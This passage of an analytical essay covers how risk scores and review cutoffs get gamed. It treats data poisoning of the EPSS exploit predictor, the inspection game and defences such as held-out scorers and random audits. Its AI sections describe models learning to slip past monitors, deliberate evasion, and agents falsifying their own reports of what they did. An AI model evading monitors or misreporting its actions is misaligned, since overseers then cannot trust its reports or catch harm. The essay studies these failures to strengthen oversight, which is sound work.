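A manager can improve a reported figure by raising the cutoff for review, and tests of the score's calibration and ranking won't detect this because the scores don't change. In the running example, the queue of 1,000 actions contains 60 of the day's 100 harmful ones. If the top 500 contain 40 of those, halving the queue raises efficiency from 6% to 8% but lowers coverage from 60% to 40%. A manager with a target for clearing the backlog has a similar reason to raise the cutoff on busy days.

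Companies rarely publish their cutoffs, so outsiders seldom see such changes. Anthropic has published figures on a similar case, in which Claude Code users loosened their own permission checks. By June 2026, the share of users who had written a rule letting shell commands run without approval was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts. These users wanted convenience and had no target to meet, but they too controlled the settings of a safeguard that slowed them down. Claude Code's auto mode limits this by ignoring the broadest of their rules while it is on.

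A company could require someone other than the queue's manager to approve a new cutoff. It could also publish coverage alongside efficiency.

### False signals in exploit prediction

EPSS uses some inputs that anyone can create, including code on GitHub and, in version 3, posts on Twitter. Jacobs and colleagues neither checked whether the posts were true nor filtered out automated accounts. In 2023 they acknowledged that attackers might poison these inputs. They had no evidence of this, just as they had none of attackers turning to low-scoring flaws. They thought that using many separate sources would limit what an attacker could achieve by poisoning some of them.

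Researchers had simulated this kind of poisoning in 2015, on a model that used tweets to detect which flaws attackers were exploiting. They estimated that an attacker could buy 15,000 Twitter accounts for less than $300 and send at least 300,000 fake tweets without any account posting suspiciously often. A million random tweets could not push the model's efficiency below 50%. Tweets that copied the wording used for exploited flaws reduced it to 30%, and making the accounts look genuine as well reduced it to about 20%. The model still did better than its baseline because it had other inputs. Limiting the model to the most informative fifth of accounts did not reduce its accuracy and gave some protection against crude attacks.

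In *Exploiting Trusted Systems* (December 2024), Ikar, a data scientist at the security company Morphisec, reported a small test on EPSS itself. Ikar chose an old flaw with no attack code on GitHub, posted ChatGPT-written tweets about it, and created a GitHub project presented as an exploit but containing only an empty file. The flaw's score rose from 0.1 to 0.14, moving it from the 41st percentile to the 51st. These scores must mean 0.1% and 0.14%, since a flaw with a 10% chance of attack would rank far above the 41st percentile.

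A rise of 0.04 percentage points would not change what a sensible team fixed first. The rank moved so far because EPSS scores cluster tightly near zero. Ikar tested only one case and accepts that something else could have caused the change, although the score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier. The test still suggests that EPSS could mistake an empty file for attack code. Version 5 has since improved the detection of such code, but Empirical Security has not said whether that version would reject Ikar's file.

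Getting a flaw ignored is harder, because an attacker can add tweets but can't delete other people's. The attacker could instead raise the scores of harmless flaws. If a team fixes the 100 highest-scoring flaws each month, raising 50 harmless ones into that group pushes 50 others out. But each harmless flaw would have to outscore a serious one, which would take a much larger increase than Ikar's test achieved.

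Attackers could more easily choose flaws that already have low scores, and the reward for doing so grows as more defenders use EPSS. *Dependabot helps users focus on the most important alerts* (2025) announced that EPSS scores would appear in GitHub's security alerts, and noted that only about 0.5% of flaws score above 50%. Many flaws in the KEV catalogue had low scores before attackers used them, but this doesn't show that attackers chose them for their low scores, because the model may have failed to predict the attacks. It would be better evidence if the share of attacks on low-scoring flaws rose after more defenders adopted EPSS, with the model unchanged.

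### Adapting to a known rule

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when people can change their behaviour in response. Suppose a company reviews every action that scores 60 or more out of 100, and each review costs a team $50 in delays. The team can lower an action's score for $5 a point, for example by rewording it or splitting it into smaller steps. It will do this for any action that scores from 60 up to just under 70, because getting below 60 costs about $50 or less.

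The company could respond by lowering the cutoff to 50. Disguising an action with a true score of 60 or more would then cost over $50, so teams would let it go to review. The company would review exactly the actions it originally wanted to, but teams whose actions have true scores in the fifties would pay up to $50 each to keep them out of the queue, even though those actions never needed review.

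Lowering a score is harmless when it also lowers the risk. The rule has worked if a team avoids review by making a backup before it deletes anything, but not if the team just calls the deletion a "clean-up", which leaves the danger unchanged. A company should therefore prefer scoring inputs that people can improve only by making the action safer.

Gaming a fixed cutoff can show up in the distribution of scores. Suppose humans review actions that score 60 or higher, and about 200 actions a day normally score 58 or 59 while another 200 score 60 or 61. A shift to 320 and 80 suggests that someone is adjusting scores to stay below the cutoff.

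### The inspection game

The inspection game describes a choice between following a rule and breaking it when someone may check. Let g be the gain from a violation that nobody discovers, F the penalty for one that someone does, and p the chance of discovery. If discovery also cancels the gain, the violator can expect:

expected gain = (1 − p) × g − p × F

Violation stops paying when p is greater than g / (g + F). If the penalty is 20 times the gain, the chance of discovery must be above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table shows how large the penalty must be under different arrangements at the company:

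| Arrangement | Chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random audits among 2,000 payments | 5% | 19g |
| 100 random audits among 99,000 actions | 0.1% | 989g |
| The same, but reviewers recognise half of violations | 0.05% | 1,979g |
| No reviews below a known cutoff | 0 | no penalty is enough |

An audit large enough to estimate the harm rate over a year may therefore do almost nothing to deter violations. Concentrating the audits on one tempting kind of action makes deterrence much easier, though other actions then get less protection.

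The company also has to keep checking when violations become rare. Suppose a review costs $5 and catching a violation saves $500. Reviews pay for themselves only while more than 1% of the reviewed actions are violations. A company that wants to save money will stop reviewing below that rate, and violations will then return. If both sides keep adjusting, the violation rate settles at 1%, however large the penalty. A harsher penalty only reduces how much checking is needed to hold it there. The company can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing.

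### Penalties for AI agents

The inspection game applies fairly well to the people behind an agent. A vendor may lose a contract if its agents hide mistakes, and an employee who disguises an agent's actions may be fired. It is less clear what would count as a penalty for the agent.

Retraining or shutdown could deter a model only if the model had aims that these would frustrate and took the chance of discovery into account. Even then, stopping one copy of an agent may matter little if a thousand others continue. Retraining a model on its discovered violations may stop them, or it may only remove the features that made them easy to spot.

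The same formula describes training more directly, with rewards in place of gains and penalties. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a violation that completes the task unnoticed, takes away 20 if the scorer flags it, and gives 0 if the model doesn't commit the violation. If the scorer flags 3% of violations of some kind, those violations earn an average of 0.97 − 0.60 = 0.37 points, so training encourages them. At 6%, the average falls to 0.94 − 1.20 = −0.26 points, so training discourages them. Training has these effects even if the model doesn't know the odds of being flagged or anticipate the penalty.

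### Selection without intent

Training that rewards unflagged outputs favours whatever the scorer misses. Suppose each of three rounds of training halves the frequency of the kinds of harm that the company's score catches and leaves the rest unchanged. The 60 harmful actions it catches each day fall to about eight, while the 40 it misses remain. Total harm falls by about half, but the share of harmful actions that the score catches drops from 60% to 16%.

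The outcome is worse if the model finds other ways to do the same thing. If half of the harmful actions that training removes reappear in forms the score misses, about 74 harmful actions a day remain and coverage is 10%. Managers who watch only the queue would see harmful actions there fall from 60 to eight and might conclude that they had nearly solved the problem.

A model may also evade a monitor deliberately, and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have reported cases of models getting past monitors. Deliberate evasion should depend on whether the model believes someone is watching, whereas a habit left by training should appear either way. A developer could compare how the model behaves when it believes it is being watched and when it believes it is not, but the result would mean little if the model could tell it was a test.

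If training has widened a blind spot in the risk score, the developer can correct it by improving the score's coverage of the kinds of harm it misses. That fix may not last if the model is evading the score deliberately, because the model could look for another gap.

### Defences

Developers can keep one scorer out of training and use it only for measurement. If flags from the training scorer fall by 90% while flags from the separate one fall by 20%, the model has probably learned to satisfy the training scorer more than to avoid harm. This check works best when the scorers are of different types, because two monitors built on the same language model may miss the same harms, and a model that learns to pass one may pass both. The separate scorer also loses independence if the developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that this scorer flags least. Random audits by people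 provide another check, as long as developers don't also train on the results.

Held-out tests apply the same idea to attacks. Anthropic reports that in tests by Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Those figures include both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. All the attacks were synthetic and designed to make the classifier fail, so the 7% figure does not measure the miss rate in ordinary use. A held-out set also loses value with each round of fixes, because the developer learns something from every result.

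Varying the cutoff unpredictably between the top 800 and the top 1,200 gives some lower-ranked actions a chance of review, but only those near the boundary. An action ranked 5,000th would still never be reviewed. The company could instead always read the top 800 and choose its other 200 reviews at random from the actions ranked 801 to 10,000. Each action in that range would have a 2.2% chance of review, enough to deter a violation if the penalty were more than 45 times the gain. Reviewers would miss between about two and 11 harmful actions a day that they now see. That is a large loss if nobody is gaming the score, but it may be justified if the worst actions have started to cluster just below the cutoff.

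The most durable protection is to use inputs that the scored party cannot write. An agent can falsify its own account of what it did more easily than a log recorded by the operating system, which is why auto mode hides that account from its checker. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues put reporters' claims in a field that does not count towards severity. But reporters can still exaggerate in any other fields they fill in themselves, so someone else has to verify those fields, for example by running the demonstration code and recording what it does.
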